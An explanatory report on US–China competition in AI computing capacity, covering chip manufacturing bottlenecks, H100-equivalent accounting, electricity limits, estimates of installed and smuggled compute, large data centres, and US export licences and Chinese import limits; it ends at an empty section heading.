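# Computing capacity, energy and chip manufacturing in US–China AI competition, and the effect of tariffs on chip supply

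## How chips, electricity and factories set a country's AI computing capacity

A country's AI computing capacity, or compute, is the amount of calculation that the AI chips available to it can perform. AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built for the parallel arithmetic of AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascend series. The United States and China lead the world in developing AI, and both governments treat the supply of these chips, and of the electricity that runs them, as strategic. Neither country controls the whole production chain. American companies design most of the world's AI chips but rely on factories in Taiwan and South Korea to make them, while China makes chips of its own with less advanced equipment.

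Developers need compute both to train models and to run them. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. If everyone on Earth did one operation per second, this would take about 400 million years. Companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and models they never release as on the final training run. Answering users, known as inference, takes roughly 100 trillion operations per response. OpenAI, which serves about a billion people, split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and inference, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A country with little compute may still produce a strong model, but its developers can try fewer ideas and serve fewer customers. AI agents increase the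 need for compute because they use far more computation per task than a chatbot.

### From design to data centre

The United States dominates the design of AI chips, the first step in making them. *What you need to know about AI chips* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Nvidia's chips made up over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon and AMD, which also design AI chips, are American too. Engineers set a chip's requirements, turn them into a model of the circuit, and use specialised software to convert that model into a physical layout (Grunewald and Phenicie, *How AI Chips Are Made*). For a leading chip, this takes a year or longer.

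Engineers design a chip's layout for a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing named in nanometres. A smaller number means more transistors fit in the same area, so the same piece of silicon can do more arithmetic. TSMC's 3-nanometre N3P process fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre. Epoch AI estimates that this is roughly twice the density of the best process that China's leading manufacturer runs in volume.

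The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. TSMC, which has most of its plants in Taiwan, makes nearly every leading AI chip. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* puts TSMC's share of the whole foundry market, including smartphone and other chips, at 73 percent in the first quarter of 2026.

A foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon. Machines coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, shine ultraviolet light through a patterned mask, and etch away the material that the developed pattern leaves exposed. They repeat this layer by layer, over hundreds of steps. The densest chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of a much shorter wavelength to print finer features. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes EUV machines, and export controls keep them out of China. A foundry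 without them can partly make up for the lack by exposing the same layer several times with older deep-ultraviolet machines, but this is slower, costs more and creates more chances for error.

This process produces the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the calculation. Yield is the share of dies that work, and it falls steeply as dies get bigger. If defects land evenly across a wafer and 60 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies escape them, only 36 percent of dies twice that size will, because both halves have to be clean. A foundry with a poor yield can therefore use many wafers and ship few chips.

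A logic die also needs a constant supply of data, and ordinary memory is too slow to provide it. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is faster because its memory dies are stacked beside the logic die, and thousands of tiny wires connect the two. Two South Korean companies, SK hynix and Samsung, dominate the HBM market. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives rounded estimates of HBM revenue share for the second quarter of 2026, with SK hynix at 50 percent, Samsung at 33 percent and the American company Micron at 18 percent.

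Advanced packaging joins the parts into one working chip, and most of this work is also done in Taiwan. In TSMC's version, CoWoS, the logic dies and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit side by side on an interposer, a thin, densely wired slice of silicon. Nvidia's Blackwell combines two large logic dies with eight HBM stacks. A fault at this stage is expensive because it can ruin a package full of good components.

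Every finished AI chip needs logic, memory and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits how many can be made. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) after that, with the memory shortage likely to last through 2027. Logic was easier to get because the four big American chip designers used only about 11 percent of the world's leading-edge wafers and could outbid phone and PC makers for more. They had few other customers to outbid for HBM or CoWoS packaging, which go almost entirely into AI chips.

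Assemblers then mount the chips on circuit boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn and Quanta do much of this work, in plants in several countries. A standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs and draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so operators run liquid coolant through metal plates on the chips.

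The last step is to install the chips in a building with enough electricity. The United States leads here, with about 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022, compared with about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The chips account for less than half of the power such a building needs. For data centres using recent Nvidia systems, Epoch AI multiplies the chips' own power by 1.53 to cover the rest of the server, by 1.14 for network switches and other computing equipment, and by 1.4 for cooling and electrical losses at peak, which gives a combined factor of 2.44. A chip rated at 1,000 watts therefore needs about 2.4 kilowatts from the grid or an on-site plant, of which about 1.7 kilowatts is IT power, the power drawn by all the computing equipment.

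### Adding up different chips

Chips differ so much in performance that a simple count is misleading, so analysts usually convert them to H100-equivalents (H100e), named after the Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the same figure for the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 H100e. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two thirds of an H100e, based on the ratio in *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025).

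Installed compute is then a sum over chip types, with *n* for the number of chips of a type and *p* for the performance of each in H100e:

**Installed compute = n₁ × p₁ + n₂ × p₂ + n₃ × p₃ + …**

One million TPUv7s equal 2.3 million H100e and 1.5 million Trainium2s equal 1 million, for a total of 3.3 million H100e. The TPUs provide more of the capacity even though there are fewer of them. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. Chip counts are rarely public, so analysts infer them from company revenues, prices and press reports. In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

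The bigger weakness is in *p*, which measures a chip's theoretical peak arithmetic performance. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out that Nvidia's H100 and H200 contain the same logic die and have the same processing performance. Each therefore counts as one H100e, but the H200 is better at inference because it has more memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units. The H200 has six stacks of newer memory, while the H100 has five of an older kind. When a model generates an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly, and much of its arithmetic capacity can sit idle in the meantime.

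Networking and software also affect how much computing a country gets from its chips. In a training run across tens of thousands of chips, each chip spends part of its time waiting for data from the others, and good software shortens the wait. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's chips deliver less in practice than their H100e rating because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Huawei compares better on networking, linking 384 chips into one high-speed system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72.

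These omissions can be large. One summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts annual growth in the world's capacity for running AI agents at 4.6-fold, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute. In benchmark results reported by Forkast, a rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips served roughly 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200, far more than the difference in peak 8-bit arithmetic would suggest. H100e is still the best common unit for comparing countries, but a gap measured in H100e probably understates the practical advantage of the country with the newest Nvidia systems.

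### Chips without power and power without chips

A chip does nothing until someone plugs it in. A country's usable compute is therefore the smaller of two quantities:

**Usable compute = the smaller of (installed compute) and (available IT power × compute per unit of IT power)**

Compute per unit of power depends on the chips. A Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia runs an estimated 81,000 H100e on 170 megawatts of IT power, or about 480 H100e per megawatt, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). At the end of 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100e on 1.9 gigawatts, or roughly 900 per megawatt. If the 1.9 gigawatts include cooling, the difference is wider. China therefore needs about twice as much electricity to do the same computing with the Ascend chips at that site.

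In a hypothetical example, country A has plenty of electricity but only a small stock of inefficient chips, so its chips limit its computing capacity. Country B has many good chips but too little power to run them all, so its capacity is limited by electricity.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | 1 million H100e | 5 million H100e |
| Compute per megawatt of IT power | 500 H100e | 1,000 H100e |
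| Available IT power | 4,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Compute the power could run | 2 million H100e | 3 million H100e |
| **Usable compute** | **1 million H100e** | **3 million H100e** |

Country A already has 2,000 megawatts to spare, so another 1,000 would not increase its usable compute, but another 500,000 H100e of chips would increase it by half. Country B is short of power. Another 1,000 megawatts would let it run 1 million of its 2 million idle H100e, while another 500,000 H100e of chips would sit idle too. Country B could also replace old chips with more efficient ones. At 1,250 H100e per megawatt, its 3,000 megawatts would run 3.75 million H100e. Country A can use inefficient chips as long as it has spare power.

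The formula is a simplification. Electricity counts only if it reaches a finished building with working cooling, and a country that generates plenty of power can still have too few grid connections where companies want to build. Ostrovsky notes that American AI companies have installed gas turbines on site to get around this problem.

### Stocks, additions and who has the chips

A country's installed compute is its total at a given date, and its new compute is what it adds in a period, usually a year. The two measures can give very different impressions because sales are growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If growth held steady at that rate, the latest year's sales would make up 60 percent of all the compute ever sold, and the latest two years' sales 84 percent. A country that added nothing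 for two years would see its share of the world total shrink to about a sixth of what it had been. Working capacity also lags sales, since installing a cluster can take weeks or months after delivery.

Figures for "American" or "Chinese" compute may count chips by location, owner or user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also build data centres outside the United States. Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries, and a count of chips on Chinese soil leaves these out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by owner and excludes smuggled chips from its Chinese total. Location is the relevant measure for questions about electricity. Use is a better guide to what a country's developers can train, but it is the hardest of the three to observe.

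### Tariffs and export controls

Governments intervene in this trade with tariffs and export controls. A tariff is a tax on imports that the importer pays to its own government. The goods still come in, but at a higher price. The American tariffs that matter most for chips are Section 232 tariffs, which the president imposes on the grounds that certain imports threaten national security. An export control limits what may leave a country, either by requiring companies to get a licence to ship listed goods or technology or by banning the shipments entirely. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its rules also cover many goods made abroad with American technology, so it can stop a Taiwanese foundry from making chips for Huawei.

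An American tariff on chips or servers raises the cost of building data centres in the United States, but buyers may purchase almost as many chips if they want them badly enough. An export control reduces the number or performance of the chips the other country can get. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, to stay within American export limits. China has answered American tariffs with its own, and it also controls exports of critical minerals that industry needs and few other countries refine, such as gallium, germanium and rare earths.

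Export restrictions can now also raise revenue, as a tax would. WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*, a commercial briefing, describes a 2026 US policy that lets leading chips go to China if the US Treasury takes a 25 percent share.

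## Computing capacity already installed in each country

About 70 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States. Estimates for China range from about 5 to about 10 percent, and smuggled chips account for most of the difference. Neither government publishes an inventory of its country's AI chips, so the public figures come from outside researchers, mainly Epoch AI. Several of Epoch AI's estimates use the same database of chip sales, so an error there would affect all of them.

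### Where the chips are

Epoch AI's figures of 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China show where chips have ended up since 2022. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz of Epoch AI published them in October 2026, using customs records and data on the chips China makes itself. The method works because almost every advanced AI chip goes through Taiwan for packaging, as the Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, so tracking shipments out of Taiwan covers most of the world's supply.

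The American share of computing power is rising. The United States took 78 percent of the compute acquired in the first half of 2026, according to 何. China has about 18 percent of the chips by number, well above its share of computing power, so the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Chinese buyers rely on weaker chips partly because export controls keep the best ones out of China.

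Customs records give the type and value of goods but don't identify the chips inside a server, so analysts have to infer them. Some smuggled chips do appear in these records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. A customs-based total for China therefore probably includes some smuggled chips, but nobody knows how many.

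### Who owns them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Their share has fallen over time. Huawei overtook Nvidia during 2025 as China's largest source of computing power, at least by rated performance, after official Nvidia exports to China paused. To estimate ownership, Epoch AI starts with the chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold or deployed, and divides them among owners using company accounts, capital spending, analysts' estimates and its own studies of large data centres.

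Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. This share is close to the 72 percent in the customs data only by coincidence, since Epoch AI's figure is based on who owns the chips and the customs figure on where they are.

The 5 percent for China leaves out smuggled chips and any computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also leaves out every Chinese chip designer except Huawei, because Epoch AI tracks only the largest designers worldwide. That omission may matter more than it used to. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026), citing Reuters on figures from the market research firm IDC, reports that about 2 million AI chips were shipped in China in the first half of 2026. By subtraction, Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon supplied roughly 390,000 of them. These second-hand unit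 counts cannot be converted into H100e, but they suggest that the true Chinese share is somewhat above 5 percent, even without counting smuggled chips.

### How much compute was smuggled

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate that 660,000 H100e, or about 3 percent of the world's stock, had entered China in breach of US export controls by the end of 2025. The 90 percent confidence interval is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e.

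Epoch AI's estimate combines two calculations. The first uses indictments and press investigations into chips that went missing from legal supply chains, and gives a median of 530,000 H100e. The second uses reporting on the size of the market inside China, and gives 700,000. Epoch AI gives more weight to the first, but the combined estimate is still close to the second because both distributions have long upper tails, and averaging them raises the median.

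Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100e. Most are unproven in court, and some of the chips may never have reached China. But investigators and journalists also miss some cases, probably most. Epoch AI's central assumption is that about a quarter of the volume becomes public, but it considers a tenth possible. This guess accounts for much of the width of the range, and the evidence does little to narrow it.

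Other estimates are similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range from 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100e for 2024 and 2025 together. ChinaTalk built on the think tank's figure and Epoch AI borrowed parts of the same model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 smuggled chips over those two years, which is close to Epoch AI's chip count of 466,000 and may not be independent of it.

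### Getting from 5 percent to 10 percent

Chip designers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chinese companies' share, "just over 5 percent", comes to about 1.05 million H100e if taken as 5.25 percent. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which the world total already counts as sales to buyers elsewhere.

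| Smuggled compute | China's total | Share of 20 million H100e |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.05 million H100e | 5.3% |
| 290,000 H100e (low) | 1.34 million H100e | 6.7% |
| 660,000 H100e (median) | 1.71 million H100e | 8.6% |
| 1.6 million H100e (high) | 2.65 million H100e | 13.3% |

At the median estimate, smuggling accounts for about 70 percent of the gap between the two estimates. The smuggling study implies a slightly higher total. In that study, the 300,000 H100e in public allegations equal a quarter of what China had bought legally or made, so the legal and domestic stock was about 1.2 million H100e. Adding the median smuggling estimate gives 1.86 million, or 9.3 percent. Chips from Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon could account for the rest of the gap.

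The dates do not quite match, however, because the customs data run into 2026, when the world's stock was growing quickly. Sales came to about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If they kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the world added about 11 million H100e in the first half of 2026, for a total of about 31 million. To hold 10 percent of that, or 3.1 million, China would have had to add about 1.4 million H100e in those six months. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips in that time, by IDC's count, which come to at most about 430,000 H100e if all of them were its Ascend 910C. Other Chinese designers, licensed Nvidia sales and further smuggling would have had to supply nearly a million more. Such a large gap suggests either that China's share was below 10 percent by mid-2026 or that the smuggled stock is above the median estimate.

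The same adjustment lowers the American share slightly, from 72 percent overall to about 69 percent at the end of 2025, as implied by the 78 percent share in the latest half-year.

These totals count chips sold. About 16 million H100e were running worldwide at the end of 2025 if chips take one quarter to go into service, or about 12 million if they take two. The same delay everywhere would reduce both countries' totals, but it would reduce the faster-growing country's total by more.

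China's total is small compared with the totals of individual American companies. The figures in this table are for the end of 2025 and come from Epoch AI, except for the two Chinese totals, which are the sums above.

| Holder or user | Compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google | about 5 million H100e | owned |
| Meta | 2.3 million H100e | owned |
| China, with median smuggling | 1.7 million H100e | owned |
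| OpenAI | 1.7 million H100e | used, mostly rented |
| China, without smuggling | 1.05 million H100e | owned |
| Anthropic | 1 million H100e or more | used, mostly rented |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million H100e | used |

OpenAI alone was using about as much compute as all Chinese companies owned combined, including smuggled chips. The Chinese total was split among Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and many others, so no Chinese developer could have had close to OpenAI's capacity from chips inside China.

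Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, which is generally legal. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, with the rest bought legally or made at home. The estimate is rough because cloud companies rarely disclose who rents what.

*WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Grunewald puts the number that have entered the mainland under the new US licences at about 40,000. Installing the chips stored in Hong Kong would add about 600,000 H100 equivalents, roughly a third of what China had at the end of 2025.

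### The 2025 survey

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) gives older figures of 75 percent for the United States and 15 percent for China. The paper uses a list of about 500 systems compiled from company announcements, web searches and the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. To be included, a system needed at least 1 percent of the performance of the world's leading AI supercomputer at the time it began operating.

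The list covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity as of March 2025. Pilz and colleagues thought the split between countries was broadly representative, but such a survey can include only what owners disclose. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch AI data through July 2025 and described the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage was limited and China's computing infrastructure was opaque.

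The survey is also out of date. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, found that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the world's capacity grew about 2.7-fold between the survey's cut-off and the end of 2025. The difference between the survey's 15 percent and the later 10 percent does not measure a decline, because the first figure is a share of known systems and the second is an estimate covering nearly all chips.

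### The largest single sites

A developer can train a larger model at a single large site than on the same number of chips scattered across the country, so the size of the biggest data centres matters as well as the national total. China's best-documented large site is Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the site's capacity from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted and measured the cooling units on each building, because a building's cooling capacity limits the power its computers can draw.

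Four buildings have enough cooling for AI chips, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts of IT power. Three appear to be running. In one image, coloured "ghosts" on the cooling fans show that the blades were moving, and another image seems to show water vapour above a cooling tower. Cottier and Bye worked out which chips Huawei was selling about four months before each building opened, and estimated a total of 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs. Each 910C counts as about 0.76 H100e. The combined total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000.

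Working capacity can fall well short of designed capacity, as it does at Horinger. The three running buildings have 170 megawatts in use. Epoch AI expects the fourth to open by late December 2026 and bring the campus to 216 megawatts. That is below the designed 286 megawatts because only about 76 percent of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied.

SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, is the world's largest AI data centre by compute. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* lists it at 1.11 million H100e and 946 megawatts of IT power as of August 2026. Horinger has 7 percent as much compute and uses 18 percent as much power. Two other Chinese sites, one run by the data centre company VNET and one by Huawei in Wuhu, may match or slightly exceed Horinger.

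Colossus 2 is about 14 times the size of Horinger, while the United States has only about seven times as much compute as China. China's chips therefore seem to be spread more thinly, which hinders the largest training runs but matters much less for serving users. The world's largest data centre held about 80,000 H100e in August 2024, according to Epoch AI, so Horinger is roughly as large as the leading site was two years ago. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 141,000 H100e in early 2028, and that Colossus 2 will have 1.8 million a year earlier.

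### Z.AI's 1-gigawatt data centre

In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had finished a 1-gigawatt data centre containing only Chinese chips. A gigawatt is almost six times the IT power in use at Horinger. If the site were full, it would be far larger than any data centre Epoch AI has documented in China.

Bloomberg's report on the Z.AI data centre came from one unnamed person, and Z.AI did not respond to a request for comment, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese AI lab just built a giant data centre*. TechNode (2026) calls the site "1GW-class" and says only part of it is operating. The source did not name the chips' supplier, but Huawei is likely, according to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, because Z.AI reportedly trained an earlier model on Ascend chips.

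Horinger's ratios show what a full site would need. It is often unclear in announcements whether a gigawatt means IT power or the power of the whole facility, so the table gives both. The second row divides by 1.4 to allow for cooling and electrical losses.

| Case | IT power | Compute | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW of IT power | 1,000 MW | 480,000 H100e | 665,000 |
| 1 GW for the whole facility | 714 MW | 340,000 H100e | 475,000 |
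| One cluster of 10,000 chips | 15 MW | 7,200 H100e | 10,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910Cs by the end of March 2026. Filling the site would have taken the equivalent of half to three quarters of them. Huawei, Alibaba and China Telecom were building their own data centres at the same time, so Z.AI is very unlikely to have obtained that many chips by July.

The same source told Bloomberg that Z.AI has several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. One such cluster needs about 15 megawatts, or 1.5 percent of a gigawatt, and the clusters may not all be at this site. No one has published how much computing the site does, so The Next Web's description of it as "a working, gigawatt-scale data centre" is premature, although the buildings and their power supply may be on that scale. Even at full capacity, the site would have at most 43 percent of the compute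 of Colossus 2.

The energy company Envision opened a campus in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, in August 2026 and described it as the world's largest single AI data centre by output. Its planned total capacity is 2 gigawatts, according to Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026). DeepSeek is building a site in the region for at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Epoch AI's projection for the next building at Horinger implies that each 950DT is equivalent to about half an H100e, so DeepSeek's planned site would have about 80,000 H100e, almost exactly the same as Horinger.

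### Why official Chinese totals do not convert

Chinese officials usually state the country's computing capacity in exaflops. One exaflop is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per second. The figure is hard to interpret without the number format, because chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. An H100 does about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 8-bit numbers, about half as many with 16-bit numbers, and about 0.07 × 10¹⁵ in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

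A total of 1,000 exaflops could therefore mean 500,000 H100s if measured at 8 bits, 1 million at 16 bits or about 15 million at 32 bits. Horinger's 81,000 H100e equal 160 exaflops at 8 bits, the format used to define the H100e unit, and roughly 80 exaflops at 16 bits.

Even knowing the format, an analyst would need a list of the chips behind an official total, with their models and whether they are running, to convert it into H100e. China does not publish such a list. National totals can include ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers, which add exaflops but are of little use for training large models. They can also include old AI chips, chips from designers that Epoch AI does not track, and capacity that a local government has announced but nobody has filled.

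## New computing capacity added each year

AI chip sales are growing so fast that a country's share of the world's compute depends mostly on how much it has added recently. China is on course to nearly double its installed compute in 2026, but its share of the world total will probably fall because the United States is adding much more.

### How additions overtake the stock

The computing power sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, doubling roughly every nine months. Growth was faster in 2023, at about sixfold, when the success of ChatGPT set off a rush to buy Nvidia's H100 chips. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

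Growth of 2.5-fold a year is about 26 percent a quarter. At that rate, sales would rise from 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025 to 5.0, 6.3, 8.0 and 10.0 million in the four quarters of 2026, or about 29 million for the year. The table uses the same annual growth rate for later years. In it, China starts with an estimated 1.71 million H100e, including the median estimate for smuggled chips, and then receives either 3 or 10 percent of the capacity added each year.

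| End of year | Added that year | World stock | China's share, with 3% of additions | China's share, with 10% of additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | | 20 million H100e | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| 2026 | 29 million H100e | 49 million H100e | 5.3% | 9.4% |
| 2027 | 73 million H100e | 122 million H100e | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| 2028 | 183 million H100e | 305 million H100e | 3.4% | 9.9% |

A country's share of the world's installed compute moves towards its share of the compute added each year, and most of the change comes in the first two years. In the 3 percent case, China's installed compute grows sixfold by the end of 2028, but its share of the world total falls by more than half.

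Errors in estimates of today's stock soon matter little. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives a figure of 15 million H100e, and starting from it would lower the world total for the end of 2027 by only 4 percent. The growth rate matters more, because if sales only doubled each year, that total would be about 95 million H100e instead of 122 million. China's share in the 3 percent case would still fall to 4.2 percent.

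### What American and Chinese designers produce

Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 23 million H100 equivalents (H100e). It estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million chips totaling 880,000 H100e, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's computing power. Huawei reaches only 6 percent even if the high end of its confidence interval is compared with the low end of Nvidia's. On these estimates, Nvidia will make about four times as many chips, and each will be on average almost seven times as powerful.

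Huawei's chip production will nearly double from about 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia's will grow by about 30 percent from the 4.5 million chips it sold that year. The total computing power of Huawei's chips will grow more slowly than their number, because the new Ascend 950 has about a third less rated performance than the older 910C. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the main limit on Huawei's output.

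Epoch AI estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the amount of memory Huawei could obtain. It expects 750,000 Ascend 950PRs (which use slower memory), 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. The total of 1.5 million matches a *Wall Street Journal* report of Huawei's shipment plans. Huawei would have to ship many more chips in the second half of the year to reach that total, since IDC counted 572,000 shipped in the first half.

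McGuire reached a similar result by a different method in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. He doubled public estimates of Huawei's production to allow for error. With 2 million chips in 2026, Huawei would still produce only 4 or 5 percent as much computing power as Nvidia.

Google alone also adds far more compute than Huawei. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Those TPUs provide 2 million H100e, twice the previous quarter's total and more than twice what Huawei will make in the whole year. Nvidia's expected output and two quarters of TPUs already come to 26 million H100e without counting Amazon's and AMD's chips, so the 29 million in the table is probably a little low.

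Other Chinese designers add less. Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon shipped roughly 390,000 chips in the first half of 2026. If these chips average half an H100e each, which is a guess, and the second half matches the first, the three companies will add about 400,000 H100e this year.

### US licences and Beijing's limits

American policy on selling chips to China has changed several times since early 2025. The Trump administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. Beijing then barred Chinese companies from importing the H20. On 8 December 2025, the administration announced it would allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power.

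The Commerce Department's new licensing policy appeared in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January. The department previously presumed that it would refuse these licences, but it now reviews them case by case for chips with a "total processing performance" below 21,000. This score is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 or H200 scores about 16,000, so the limit is about 1.3 H100e. Nvidia's B300 scores about 54,000, so the policy does not cover it.

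The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order or divert factory capacity from chips for American customers. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. A US laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Chips that pass through the United States on the way to China also incur a 25 percent tariff.

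Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. By May 2026 Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. But in July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

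Beijing had become the main obstacle to Nvidia chip imports. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that Chinese officials told companies in July they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips. Officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference, which would give domestic designers a protected market.

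The first deliveries under this system came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but buyers had to keep most of them outside mainland China. By early November, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper products, the family that includes the H200, to China. She said Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October, but did not explain why shipments had stopped or say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, noted that Nvidia also left Chinese data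 centre revenue out of its next forecast.

Nvidia's $2.4 billion seems too low to account for the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong. Prices in AsiaOne imply that an eight-chip H200 server cost about 2 million yuan in late 2025, or roughly $35,000 per chip. Even at half that price, $2.4 billion would buy only about 140,000 chips. Kessler's testimony makes large sales before the quarter began unlikely. The stockpile may be smaller than Reuters' two unnamed sources said, or it may include chips that Nvidia has not yet counted as sales to China.

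Chinese companies have also tried to buy a weaker Nvidia product that needs no such exception. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered over 3 million RTX PRO 5500 graphics cards at a total list price of more than $35 billion, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* that Nvidia might fill only 5 to 10 percent of those orders. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* later put the orders at $70 billion and the share Nvidia could deliver at about 1 percent, because of supply shortages. At the original average price, 1 percent would be about 60,000 cards.

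### Smuggled and rented chips

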